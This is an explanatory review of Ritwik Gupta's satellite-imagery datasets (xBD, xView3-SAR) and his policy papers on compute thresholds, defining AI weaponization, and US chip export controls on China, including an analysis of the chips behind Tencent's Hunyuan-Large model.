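# Ritwik Gupta on open-source AI, national security and China

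## Gupta's career and his disaster-imagery datasets

Ritwik Gupta is a computer vision researcher who works with satellite and radar images and also writes about how governments should handle AI with military uses. He argues that US policy misidentifies dangerous AI systems because it focuses on model size, computing power and chips, when data and demonstrated effects matter more. His coauthors on this argument include Andrew Reddie and Leah Walker of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university group that studies technology and security. Gupta earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Pittsburgh in 2017 and led a lab on AI for disaster response at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre. He also worked on machine learning for Apple's Vision Pro headset. He received his doctorate in 2025 from the University of California, Berkeley,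 where he belonged to the Berkeley AI Research Lab and held a fellowship at the Risk and Security Lab.

Gupta has also held government posts. Lawfare's *Ritwik Gupta*, an author page from his doctoral years, lists him as Technical Director for Autonomy at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the US Defense Department office that brings commercial technology into military use, and as an adviser to the FBI on AI. In January 2026 his homepage, *Ritwik Gupta*, still listed the DIU post as current but no longer mentioned the FBI. The University of Maryland (2026) announced in February that he would join its computer science department that summer, and its faculty page, *Ritwik Gupta*, gave the date as July. The Defense Department has also paid for part of his research, according to the acknowledgements of *Tinted Frames* (2026), a paper on how AI models read images. His biography at Tech Policy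 Press carries a disclaimer that his views are not the department's official position.

The policy papers, including *The LLM Mirage* (2026), are written for readers who already know some terms. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though its training data is often not released. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Chip export controls are the US rules, in force since October 2022, that require a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China and some other countries.

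### xBD: images from before and after

Gupta's best-known technical work started from the problem of assessing building damage after disasters. Within a day or two of a wildfire or hurricane, officials need to know which buildings are damaged and how badly, and they usually send people to look. In *Detecting Change With Artificial Intelligence*, an article from AFCEA, a US military communications association, Gupta said these people face downed power lines and fires that may still be burning. A satellite can photograph the same area without risk to anyone, but somebody then has to judge thousands of roofs by eye. A computer vision model could do that faster if it had enough labelled examples to learn from.

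Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019) set out to supply them in *xBD*. They took images of 11 disasters from the catalogue that the satellite company Maxar opens to the public after major crises. They worked with Maxar and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's mapping agency, to release images of eight more. The 19 events range from the Alabama tornadoes of 2011 to the Midwest floods of 2019 and include earthquakes, tsunamis, wildfires and a volcanic eruption in Guatemala.

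xBD pairs an image of each place before a disaster with one taken after it. Annotators outlined each building on the earlier image, because a destroyed building may leave little to trace on the later one. The team then laid these outlines over the later image, and annotators graded the damage inside each one. After the grading, the team shifted the later images slightly to fix outlines that didn't line up with the buildings, which happens when the camera angle differs between the two dates. Experts from the California Air National Guard, NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) checked random samples, found 2–3% of the labels wrong and corrected them.

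Grading needed a scale, and the agencies did not share one. FEMA's scale suited hurricanes and earthquakes, California's fire service used another for burnt homes, and many analysis centres only sorted buildings into damaged and undamaged. Gupta's group brought the agencies together on a series of conference calls, and they settled on four levels:

- **0, no damage:** no sign of water, burns or structural harm.
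- **1, minor damage:** for instance a partly burnt building, missing pieces of roof or visible cracks.
- **2, major damage:** part of a wall or roof has collapsed, or water or mud surrounds the building.
- **3, destroyed:** the building has collapsed completely, is scorched, lies under water or mud, or is gone.

Gupta and colleagues offered this Joint Damage Scale as a first attempt, not an authoritative rating. They accepted that using one set of words for fires, floods and lava would make some labels noisy.

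The finished dataset has 22,068 images and 850,736 building annotations, and the published area is about 45,362 square kilometres. The counts for the separate damage levels, including buildings that annotators could not classify, add up to 425,368. This is exactly half the number of annotations, so each building evidently counts once in the earlier image and once in the later one. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, give the image size as 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, at roughly 0.3 to 0.8 metres per pixel. Even at 0.8 metres per pixel, 22,068 such images cover only about 15,000 square kilometres, so the published area may refer to the larger scenes from which the team cut its images.

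### The xView2 challenge

The team built xBD for xView2, the sequel to an earlier DIU contest on satellite images. The exercise before it used xView, a dataset with a million labelled objects in 60 classes. Gupta did not co-write *xView* (2018), the paper by Lam, Kuzma and six others that introduced that dataset, though it is sometimes grouped with his work. His involvement began with xView2. When DIU launched the contest in 2019, the Department of Defense's *Eye In the Sky* announced $150,000 in prize money and three tracks. Teams could publish their models under an open licence, grant the government rights to use them, or keep all rights and let DIU only test them.

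The task, as Melamed and colleagues (2022), in *xFBD*, set it out, had two parts. Given a pair of images, a system had to mark which pixels belonged to buildings and then assign a damage level to those pixels. The score combined the two:

score = 0.3 × F1 (finding buildings) + 0.7 × F1 (grading damage)

F1 is a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of a model's positive calls that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the model finds. It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. For the damage part, the organisers took the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the four damage levels, as described in *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026).

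Gupta and colleagues supplied a simple baseline model as a starting point. It reached an overall weighted F1 of 0.2654. Its results by damage level explain most of that:

| Damage level | Labelled buildings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 313,033 | 0.877 | 0.533 | 0.663 |
| Minor damage | 36,860 | 0.197 | 0.113 | 0.144 |
| Major damage | 29,904 | 0.726 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
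| Destroyed | 31,560 | 0.505 | 0.432 | 0.466 |

The model found fewer than one in 200 of the buildings with major damage, and often labelled them as minor damage instead. The four F1 scores average 0.32, but their harmonic mean, which the lowest score dominates, is about 0.03. The baseline outlined buildings fairly well, with an overlap that corresponds to an F1 of about 0.80. The contest formula combines the harmonic mean and the outline score into a total of about 0.26, nearly all of it for finding buildings rather than judging their condition.

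Gupta and colleagues blamed the training, which had not compensated for the rarity of the damaged classes, and added that minor and major damage look much alike from above. They did not use plain accuracy because a model that answered "no damage" every time would be right for about 75% of buildings but useless to a fire service. Under the contest formula, the same model would score zero for damage.

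Competitors quickly improved on the baseline. The contest had drawn some 2,000 submissions when it ended in January 2020. *3rd place solution for xView2 Damage Assessment Challenge* (Khvedchenya, 2020) reports a score of 0.805 on the hidden test images. That entry combined several networks and gave the rare classes extra weight in training, which the baseline did not do. The Defense Innovation Unit cites an "80% damage assessment success rate" and a winner 266% more accurate than the baseline. The first figure appears to be the contest score, which is not the percentage of buildings graded correctly. The second is hard to reproduce, since going from 0.2654 to a little over 0.80 is a gain of roughly 200%.

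Gupta's group merged the contest's most accurate entry, which placed first, with its fastest, which placed fifth, and spent eight months turning the code into a working prototype. In the AFCEA article he named five Californian fires in 2020 where responders used the prototype, including the Glass and Silverado fires, and three hurricanes, Laura, Delta and Zeta, where it gave FEMA preliminary damage assessments. DIU adds the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020, and SatSummit's *Ritwik Gupta* (2024), a conference biography, adds the Turkey–Syria earthquake of 2023. These accounts come from the people who built or commissioned the tool, or from biographies of them. They establish that agencies used it but give no error rate from the field, so it is difficult to judge how much it helped.

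Seven years on, xBD is still the standard test. *HASTE* (2026), which presents a newer platform for the same job, credits xBD and xView2 with having "set the terms for this field". The 2019 baseline, however, is history. Guo and colleagues report that recent methods have converged at an average F1 of about 0.80 across the damage levels, with about a point between them. (They score building by building, so the number is not comparable with the contest's, despite the resemblance.)

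Their more interesting finding is that the models judge buildings partly by their surroundings. Damage clusters, and most buildings in xBD are in the same state as their neighbours, so a model can score well by judging the neighbourhood instead of the building. Guo and colleagues tested nine models by moving buildings, with every pixel unchanged, into different surroundings. Outside floods, the models labelled 73–87% of intact buildings as damaged when they were placed in a damaged neighbourhood. The models also missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stand among intact ones. Such buildings make up only 10% of the damaged buildings in xBD outside floods, but they made up 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes. Combining an add-on that assesses only the building with a second component trained to discount the surroundings cut the false alarms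 in moved buildings by 40–69%.

In their review of the field, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion. They find that a single overall score is a fragile basis for ranking methods and that models still have trouble with disasters and regions absent from their training data. This also matters for military use. Guo and colleagues count missile and artillery strikes among the causes of isolated damage, so a civilian model with an excellent record on hurricanes could do poorly on a shelled city, even though the two tasks look alike.

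### xView3-SAR and dual use

The two tasks are more similar for ships. Many vessels carry a transponder that broadcasts their position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and crews that fish illegally often switch it off. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset for finding these "dark vessels". Gupta was one of the paper's three equal lead authors. The dataset contains 991 images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, which use synthetic aperture radar to see at night and through cloud. The images cover 43.2 million square kilometres and include 243,018 labelled objects.

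Labelling was the difficult part, because a ship on these images is a few bright pixels and the ships that matter most appear in no public record. Paolo and colleagues combined two methods. An algorithm matched radar detections to AIS broadcasts, which gave reliable information on the type and length of ships that transmit. AIS alone would have left out the vessels the project was looking for, so professional labellers then searched 437 of the images by eye and added objects the algorithm had missed.

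DIU ran the xView3 contest on this data in 2021 with Global Fishing Watch, which tracks fishing fleets by satellite. Global Fishing Watch (2022) counted 1,900 registrants from 67 countries. Entrants had to detect objects at sea, tell vessels from fixed structures such as wind turbines, tell fishing boats from other vessels, and estimate length. The ranking multiplied the detection score by a factor based on the other tasks, so a model that missed ships could not make up for it on those tasks. The winning model scored 0.6177, compared with 0.1904 for the organisers' reference model. It was good at telling vessels from fixed structures (F1 of 0.94) and fishing boats from other vessels (0.84), but weak within two kilometres of the shore (0.53), where rocks and piers produce similar echoes.

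Little of this is specific to fishing. A warship with its transponder off is also a bright return with no matching broadcast, and a model of this kind would plausibly report it as a non-fishing vessel and estimate its length, which would be useful to a navy. Gupta (2024) made the general point in *Governing and Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, his slides for a Berkeley lecture, writing of AI's potential for good and for bad that "the same models can be used for both". The project's backers also had interests beyond fishing. The Defense Department funded it, and the partners included the US Coast Guard and the National Maritime Intelligence-Integration Office.

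Paolo and colleagues defined no class for warships and reported no test on them, so telling a frigate from a freighter would require more labels. Sentinel-1 also passes over most coastal waters only once every 6 to 12 days, which is often enough to study a fishing ground but not to track a fleet. A naval version would mainly need different data, with more frequent images and labeled examples of warships.

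They would not need a large computer, because the contest required every entry to process a full radar image within 15 minutes on a machine with a single graphics processor. The winning model took about 13 minutes. DIU published the code and weights of the five best entries for anyone to download.

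## What makes an AI system dangerous: data and effects or model size

Laws on advanced AI mostly select models by size, so they do not cover a ship detector that runs on one graphics processor. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) call this approach short-sighted. They argue that a model endangers the public only when combined with particular data and a particular use. They count anything a model takes in during training or use as data. As an extreme example, they say that a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapon design.

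The argument has three premises. First, governments and researchers define powerful models in conflicting ways. Second, training keeps getting more efficient, so a capable model can fall below any compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Third, small models with the right data can match large ones at specific tasks.

### Conflicting definitions

Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for models that learn from large amounts of unlabelled data. "Frontier model" followed in 2023, and governments added "dual-use" and "general-purpose". Gupta and colleagues compared seven papers, proposals and laws that use these terms. Four set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25, one bill mentions both figures, and the Stanford paper gives none. Four of the seven refer to "large" datasets without saying how large.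 Outside estimates collected by Gupta's group put the training of GPT-4 at about 2.2 × 10^25 operations and Gemini 1.5 at about 5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold but below the American one of 10^26.

The 10^26 figure entered US policy through President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A Commerce Department rule from the same month used training compute to decide which model weights needed export restrictions, but within four months the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The figure remains in state law, where California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

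Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must do extra testing and reporting. The rules on such models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. European law relies less on compute than the comparison of thresholds suggests, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in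 the Act's Annex XIII that include the size and quality of the training data.

The first premise is true but doesn't prove much, since countries also disagree about speed limits even though speed matters. A compute threshold determines which developers have to test and report. It can do that even if it is a poor measure of danger, as long as most of the models worth testing are above it. Whether they are depends on the other two premises.

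### Efficiency and small models

The evidence for the efficiency premise is weaker than it looks because it measures the compute needed to run a model, while compute thresholds apply to training compute. Gupta and colleagues write that in less than a year, image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, rose from 81.8% to 84.4% while the required operations fell by 42%, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion. These figures come from *MViTv2* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which counts the operations a model needs to classify one image of 224 by 224 pixels.

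The figure still has some value, because a model that uses less computation per image also needs less to train on the same number of images. But the amount used in training is far below any legal threshold. Li and colleagues went through 1.28 million images 300 times in training. If training on an image takes about three times as many operations as classifying it, which is the usual rule of thumb, the total is about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, less than 1/800,000 of the European threshold.

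A second example, a method called Pixelfly, does concern training. It makes most of a network's connections sparse while keeping the accuracy. Gupta's group reports that it cuts parameters by 68% and training operations by 200% on average. A count can't fall by more than 100%, so the 200% is presumably based on comparing the old number of operations with the new one.

Even with better numbers, the premise would show only that a fixed threshold goes out of date. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024), which also calls for regulators to pay more attention to data, makes the same point and concludes that thresholds must come down steadily. Repeatedly lowering a threshold is inconvenient for regulators, but it is a smaller problem than having a threshold that measures the wrong thing.

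For the premise about small models, Gupta's group compares two systems on RefCOCO, a test in which a model reads a phrase such as "the giraffe on the right standing tall" and marks the matching pixels. The score is intersection over union, the area where the model's outline and the correct one overlap, divided by the area they cover together. The original papers, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Segmentation at Arbitrary Granularity with Language Instruction*, and Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, show that the comparison is not like for like:

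| | UniLSeg | PaliGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tsinghua University, ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong | Google |
| Parameters | 170 million | 3 billion |
| Score | 81.7 | 73.4 |
| Type of score | Overall | Mean |
| Image size in pixels | 480 × 480 | 224 × 224 |

An overall score pools the pixels of the whole test set, so large objects count for more, while a mean score gives each example equal weight. Resolution matters as well. On two other parts of RefCOCO, PaliGemma gains about three points when it works with images of 896 by 896 pixels. UniLSeg still leads there by 4.5 and 6 points, though the two types of score differ on those parts too. The small model probably is better at this task, but by less than the 8.3 points in the table. (A figure caption in *Data-Centric AI Governance* gives the gap as 9.4.)

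UniLSeg is also small only in its parameter count. Liu and colleagues trained it on 192 data-centre graphics processors with about 126 million pairs of outlines and captions, which they produced automatically with other AI models. That supports the claim that data can make up for size, but making the data also took a good deal of computing power. Neither model comes anywhere near 10^25 operations, so a compute threshold at that level would exempt both, and the comparison can't show that it sorts models wrongly.

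Gupta and colleagues cite a similar case among language models, in which a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3.5 at answering questions after its developers trained it to work with retrieved documents. The premise is therefore well supported for narrow tasks, but less so for broad ability, since the scaling research they cite finds that developers get the most from extra compute by enlarging the model and the dataset in equal proportion. Training compute grows with both, so a compute threshold already reflects how much data a model was trained on, though not what that data contains.

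### Governing the data

The content of the data matters because models have two abilities, which Gupta and colleagues call retrieval and derivation. Retrieval means returning information that was in the data. Models memorise parts of their training data, and they are more likely to memorise unusual or repeated items than average ones, so a model can still reproduce a few harmful documents from among billions of harmless ones. Researchers have extracted memorised personal details of dozens of people from ChatGPT. A model can also retrieve information from sources outside its training data, such as a company database that a user connects to it.

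Derivation means combining pieces of data into something that none of them contained. In the authors' example, a system reads introductory physics and chemistry textbooks and works out how to build a toy rocket. More dangerously, a system might read the description of a software flaw and write code that exploits it. Derived content is harder to check than retrieved content because there is no original to compare it with.

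Their main legal proposal is to use existing laws on sensitive data. Rules on personal information, child sexual abuse material and classified documents could apply to training sets, so that developers would remove such material before spending money on computation. Lists of banned websites and keywords can filter out some of it, and AI classifiers are better at judging context, though far from perfect.

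This would help with retrieval but would do little about derivation. The paper itself says the ingredients can be mundane, and no law restricts textbooks or ordinary source code. Filtering them out would also ruin the model for legitimate work. Derivation was at an early stage when the paper was written in 2024 and is much stronger now, so the gap in the proposal has widened.

Hausenloy and colleagues add that data is hard to control in practice. Any number of people can use the same data at once, copying it costs almost nothing, and developers can generate synthetic data in secret. A dataset fits on a hard drive, whereas a large training run needs a data centre that inspectors can find. The group still thinks data is worth governing, for instance by requiring data vendors to verify their customers' identities, but as a complement to controls on compute and tests of finished models.

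Gupta's group also sketches a way to evaluate models and data together, called the fluency-correctness curve. Fluency is command of an answer's form, such as its grammar, and correctness is whether the answer is right. A model that replies "rock, water" when asked what Saturn's rings consist of is neither fluent nor reliable. The group supposes that adding parameters helps most until a model is large enough to be fluent at a given kind of output, and that better data helps more after that. An evaluator would plot a model's performance on each risky task along the curve, and the developer would then decide whether to shrink the model or prune its data. The group concedes that fluency and correctness partly depend on each other. It proposes a research plan but presents no measured curve, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

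They name two assumptions that, if wrong, would force them to revisit the paper. The first is that no powerful model can reason without having memorised some data. This is still literally true, since every current model learns from data, but it is less reassuring than it seems because a model can learn a dangerous skill from harmless examples. The second is that dataset distillation, which shrinks the number of examples a model needs, is still some way off. If a few hundred examples were enough to teach a dangerous skill, regulators would have very little to monitor.

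### A definition based on effects

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie focus on what a model can do rather than what goes into it. The "mirage" is the belief that the computing power ("compute") used to build a system determines how dangerous it is. They trace it partly to Ben Buchanan, who in 2020 described data, algorithms and compute as the "AI triad", the three inputs that determine what an AI system can do. Buchanan considered compute the best of the three for policy to target, because few places make advanced chips and officials can inspect and license them. Gupta and Reddie accept that compute is a bottleneck for frontier research but object to using it as a proxy for weapons risk. They argue that because Washington never specified the harm it wanted to prevent, controlling compute became the goal, and officials could bargain those controls away when industrial priorities changed,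 as happened with chip exports.

They propose to fill the gap by defining AI weaponization as the intentional use, or the "objective immediate capability", of an AI system to cause harm, create an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or materially help with either.

Intentional use depends on the user's purpose, so it covers a terrorist group that misuses a model but not a researcher who studies toxins. Because intent is hard to prove, capability alone is enough for a system to count as weaponized. This includes any system that can design new pathogens or write attacks on undiscovered software flaws (zero-day exploits), whatever its developer intended.

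The harm can be physical, digital or psychological. Digital harm includes destroying data and disabling infrastructure, and psychological harm includes deepfakes and propaganda at a scale meant to incite violence or disrupt civic life. Asymmetric advantage covers systems that injure nobody directly but help a small force neutralise a larger one, for example through intelligence analysis or logistics. This is the loosest part of the definition, because good logistics software helps an army for much the same reasons that it helps a supermarket, and Gupta and Reddie want to exclude routine commercial efficiency.

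The clause on material help covers systems that reduce the skill, time or resources needed for an attack, such as a model that finds a workable way to synthesise a nerve agent. The clause applies only if the harmful use is possible immediately or after "low-resource modifications".

Gupta and Reddie take their focus on effects from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. US domestic law defines a firearm by its mechanism, as something that expels a projectile with an explosive. Humanitarian law regulates "means and methods" of warfare, which can include a virus or a piece of code. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, and the review covers the weapon's effects and foreseeable use.

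The analogy supports defining weapons by what they do, but it doesn't settle who may have them. Under Article 36, a state reviews weapons that it is developing or acquiring. Export controls and release rules are meant to keep a capability away from others, often before anyone has built a weapon with it. The United States has also never ratified the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

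### Live benchmarks and their risks

Applying the definition requires measuring capability. *The LLM Mirage* proposes that CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, design the tests. They would run on "NAIRR Secure", a facility with no outside network connections that would be part of the National AI Research Resource, which provides computing to researchers. Chipmakers would have to lend new hardware for testing before they could get an export licence, and companies with large proprietary datasets for AI training would supply a representative sample. Academics and other trusted outsiders would then build the best algorithms they could with these resources, and evaluators would keep testing the results.

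Each benchmark would specify its data, its measure of success, the operating conditions and the hardware. In a chemical test, a model would have to design a new toxic molecule or a route to make one, since describing a known nerve agent proves little. A cyber test would measure how quickly a model finds flaws and how often its attacks work, and a military test would check target recognition with degraded sensors. Compute limits would remain but would be based on test results, and the Commerce Department would have to update them at once if a dangerous task proved possible on mid-range processors.

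Gupta and Reddie concede that a central evaluator can become a bottleneck that favours those with privileged access, and that developers can tune their systems to the tests. Deciding what to measure involves contested values, and a programme built around state security may draw attention away from harm to civilians. They therefore want evaluators who are independent of the companies, published methods with narrow redactions, and a say for outside researchers and civil society.

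Their plan has two further problems. It would pay researchers to build the most capable systems for dangerous tasks, and the successful ones would count as weaponized under the definition. Its tests may also be too easy. The suggested test for cyber skills is the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of programs with known flaws, so a model could score well by memorising the answers. The damage-assessment models trained on xBD had a related weakness, since they scored well partly by assessing a building's neighbourhood.

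### Three test cases

The paper gives a crop-monitoring model as an example of a system outside the definition, because it would need substantial retraining to identify military targets. The paper doesn't define where "low-resource" retraining ends and "substantial" retraining begins, and retraining can take little time and computing power. Beyer and colleagues adapted PaliGemma to new tasks in between 20 minutes and 10 hours on a small cluster of Google's AI chips. Collecting labelled images is most of the work, so a model's status could change when somebody publishes the right dataset, such as Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin set of labelled images of US and allied destroyers. The exclusion is sensible for most farm software, but a regulator would have to keep checking what data was available.

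The definition does much better with a small drone-targeting model. *The LLM Mirage* cites models that Ukraine's forces use, which have millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models. They run on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. They would fall below any compute threshold, but the definition covers them by both use and capability. It provides no way to stop them, however. The hardware is too common to restrict, and copies of the data are hard to control.

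The third case is a general language model that can find unknown software flaws and write working exploits. Under the authors' wording, it is weaponized whatever its developer intended, even when a company uses it to find and repair flaws in its own products. The authors would exempt a large general model if there were no credible way to misuse it, but this one plainly can be misused. They also don't say whether evaluators should test a model with its safeguards on or off, which could decide the result.

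This case is a problem for another claim in the paper, that the most consequential AI applications are "not frontier large language models" but specialised systems for jobs such as target recognition and battle damage assessment. The paper bases this claim on the cost of war, arguing that a drone worth thousands of dollars that destroys equipment worth millions can wear down a richer opponent. The claim is convincing for that kind of fighting, but the paper also lists offensive cyber operations among its three main categories of risk, and in 2026 the largest general models are the best at finding unknown flaws. To support their point that AI reduces the skill and time a cyber attack takes, Gupta and Reddie cite, among other sources, Anthropic's 2025 report on an espionage campaign that misused the company's own frontier model.

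The claim holds for drones but not for cyber operations, where size is currently a useful warning sign. The definition still works because it doesn't mention size and so covers large and small models alike. A compute threshold would catch the first models to acquire the skill but miss smaller ones that acquire it later, as training becomes more efficient. Continuous testing would be most useful for finding those smaller models.

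## Chip export controls on China

Compute thresholds apply to models, but US policy towards China mainly restricts the chips used to train them. Gupta at first supported these restrictions. In *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Gupta and Reddie (2023) compared China's talent and resources to fuel and advanced chips to engines. They wrote that withholding the chips could preserve a US "moat" that would be hard to cross in the near term.

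They complained that the limits had gaps. The October 2022 rules covered chips that matched Nvidia's A100, then in high demand for AI work, both in calculating speed and in how fast they exchanged data with other chips (600 gigabytes per second or more). Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower connections, for the Chinese market. Gupta and Reddie worried more about deep learning accelerators, chips that perform only the few operations neural networks need. Cerebras makes one from an entire silicon wafer, with 123 times as many processing cores as an A100. It holds so much on one chip that connections to other chips hardly matter, and by Gupta and Reddie's account it fell below the limits.

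They wanted the Commerce Department to assess chips on particular kinds of AI work, update the limits every two years and reconsider its metrics every five. They also found it hard to imagine Chinese investment in advanced AI chips paying off within a decade. The department closed the Cerebras gap the next month by dropping connection speed as a condition.

### How the rules score a chip

Since that revision, the rules have relied on a score called total processing performance (TPP):

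TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Bit length is the length of the numbers. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher just because its maker quotes its speed on shorter numbers. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. Both give a score of 4,992, just above the main limit of 4,800.

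*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) uses the example of the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers that performs 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so it isn't doubled, and the card's score is 330.3 × 16 = 5,284.8. Nvidia then made the RTX 4090D for China and had to cut performance by only a little over 9% to comply.

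A second set of limits applies to data-centre chips that score less than 4,800 but pack a lot of performance into a small area. One of these limits starts at 2,400, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, scores just below it. These are the scores at Nvidia's specified speeds:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Score | Export to China in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | Restricted |
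| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,284.8 | Restricted |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Restricted |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Allowed |

*Whack-a-Chip* puts the H20 at three-quarters of an H100's performance, citing a report on the technology site Wccftech. The H20's specified performance is about 15% of the H100's for the arithmetic that dominates training. The H20 has more memory than the usual H100, 96 gigabytes against 80, but the score does not include memory.

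### Hunyuan-Large

*Whack-a-Chip*, subtitled "The Futility of Hardware-Centric Export Controls", appeared 14 months after the essay and reached a much harsher conclusion. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. The model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 on several tests. Gupta and colleagues argue that Tencent trained it on H20s, which were legal to export, and made up for the weaker chips with better software.

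One of the methods is a design called a mixture of experts. Hunyuan-Large has 389 billion parameters but uses only 52 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), the technical report by Tencent's team, explains that every token passes through one shared "expert", a section of the network, and one of 16 specialised experts that the model selects. The amount of arithmetic depends on the 52 billion parameters used, but the chips still have to store all 389 billion.

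Tencent also used bfloat16, a number format with 16 bits instead of the standard 32. It covers the same range as the 32-bit format but keeps fewer digits, which neural networks tolerate well. Each number takes up half the memory, and training that mixes the two formats can run up to 2.5 times as fast on an A100.

Even at 16 bits, the parameters fill 778 gigabytes, slightly more than eight H20s can hold. Training needs far more memory, because the system also stores a correction for each parameter and a record of earlier corrections. DeepSpeed, a free library from Microsoft, splits all of this across many chips, which send each other the pieces they need. Waiting for data slows the chips down, so Tencent's scripts let them exchange it directly instead of through the main processor.

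Gupta's group then asked whether the published code alone would reveal the hardware, and narrowed the options in three steps:

1. The scripts use NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between chips, which points to Nvidia rather than AMD.
2. They use bfloat16, which Nvidia's chips have supported only since the Ampere generation, the one that includes the A100.
3. They turn on direct data exchange across a network, a feature that Nvidia reserves for its data-centre chips.

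None of the steps is conclusive. AMD's library copies NCCL's interface, and Nvidia enforces the restriction in the third step through software rather than the chip itself. Even if all three steps hold, the A100, H100 and H20 remain possible, and the authors acknowledge that the code cannot narrow the list further.

Their evidence on the H20 comes from Tencent. They write that the project's README, the file that introduces the code, "explicitly states" that Tencent trained the model on H20s. A copy of the README from 13 November 2024 at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, gives weaker support. Its training section covers fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. Tencent reports there that it tested fine-tuning on H20s, and elsewhere that running the model at 16 bits takes 16 H800s or H20s. The model card, Tencent's *Hunyuan Large*, doesn't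 name any training chips.

The evidence shows that Tencent had H20s and could fine-tune the model on them, but not which chips it used for the original training. The argument by elimination has the same weakness, because it relies on scripts Tencent released for fine-tuning. An obvious alternative is the H800, an H100 with slower connections that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. If Tencent used H800s, the case is less an example of clever software than of an early limit that let through chips nearly as fast as the best American ones.

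The H20 claim is still plausible. By the formula in Tencent's technical report, training on 7 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. If chips run at 40% of their top speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, Tencent would have needed about 7,600 H20s for three months, or about 1,100 H100s. A company of its size could manage that, but it would have had to buy, power and connect nearly seven times as many chips as with H100s.

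Gupta's group has better evidence that Tencent also used restricted chips, because Tencent's own researchers reported it. They named A100s in the code for an image generator in May 2024, and a paper on a video-game generator, apparently a renamed Tencent project, mentions eight H100s. The A100s are weak evidence, since China could buy them freely before October 2022. The H100s are stronger evidence, though eight fill only one server and a company could have rented them abroad. Gupta's group lists stockpiling, resellers, foreign subsidiaries and rented computing as the main ways around the rules.

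### Do the limits slow China down?

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, trained its reasoning model R1 on H800s, according to a policy analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). R1 caused a one-day fall of 3.1% in the Nasdaq share index. *The LLM Mirage* counts R1 among the models trained on chips that complied with the controls. The H800 did comply before October 2023, but a critic would say that R1's success shows only that the limit was too loose and officials had to tighten it.

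Gupta and colleagues reply that chipmakers will build chips just under any limit, because the Chinese market is too valuable to give up. They put Chinese spending on video-game hardware alone at $33 billion. They add that a lower limit would cost American companies more and would not affect chips that China had already stockpiled or could make itself.

The RTX 4090D shows that the incentive is real, but a chip just below a low limit is a much worse chip. Nvidia cut the RTX 4090's performance by about 9% to make the 4090D, whereas the H20 has about 85% less performance than an H100. The argument about China's own chips is stronger, and the authors had changed their minds about it. By late 2024, they thought Chinese hardware could eventually match American hardware and that the larger obstacle would be the software needed to use it well.

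More efficient training also helps whoever has more chips. In early 2025, Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* estimated that better algorithms halve the cost of training about every eight months. At that rate, a final training run for a model at the level of GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million, so the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model did not show a major advance in efficiency. American companies can use the same methods on far larger clusters. Tencent's methods were also public, since Google had introduced bfloat16 and Microsoft had written DeepSpeed.

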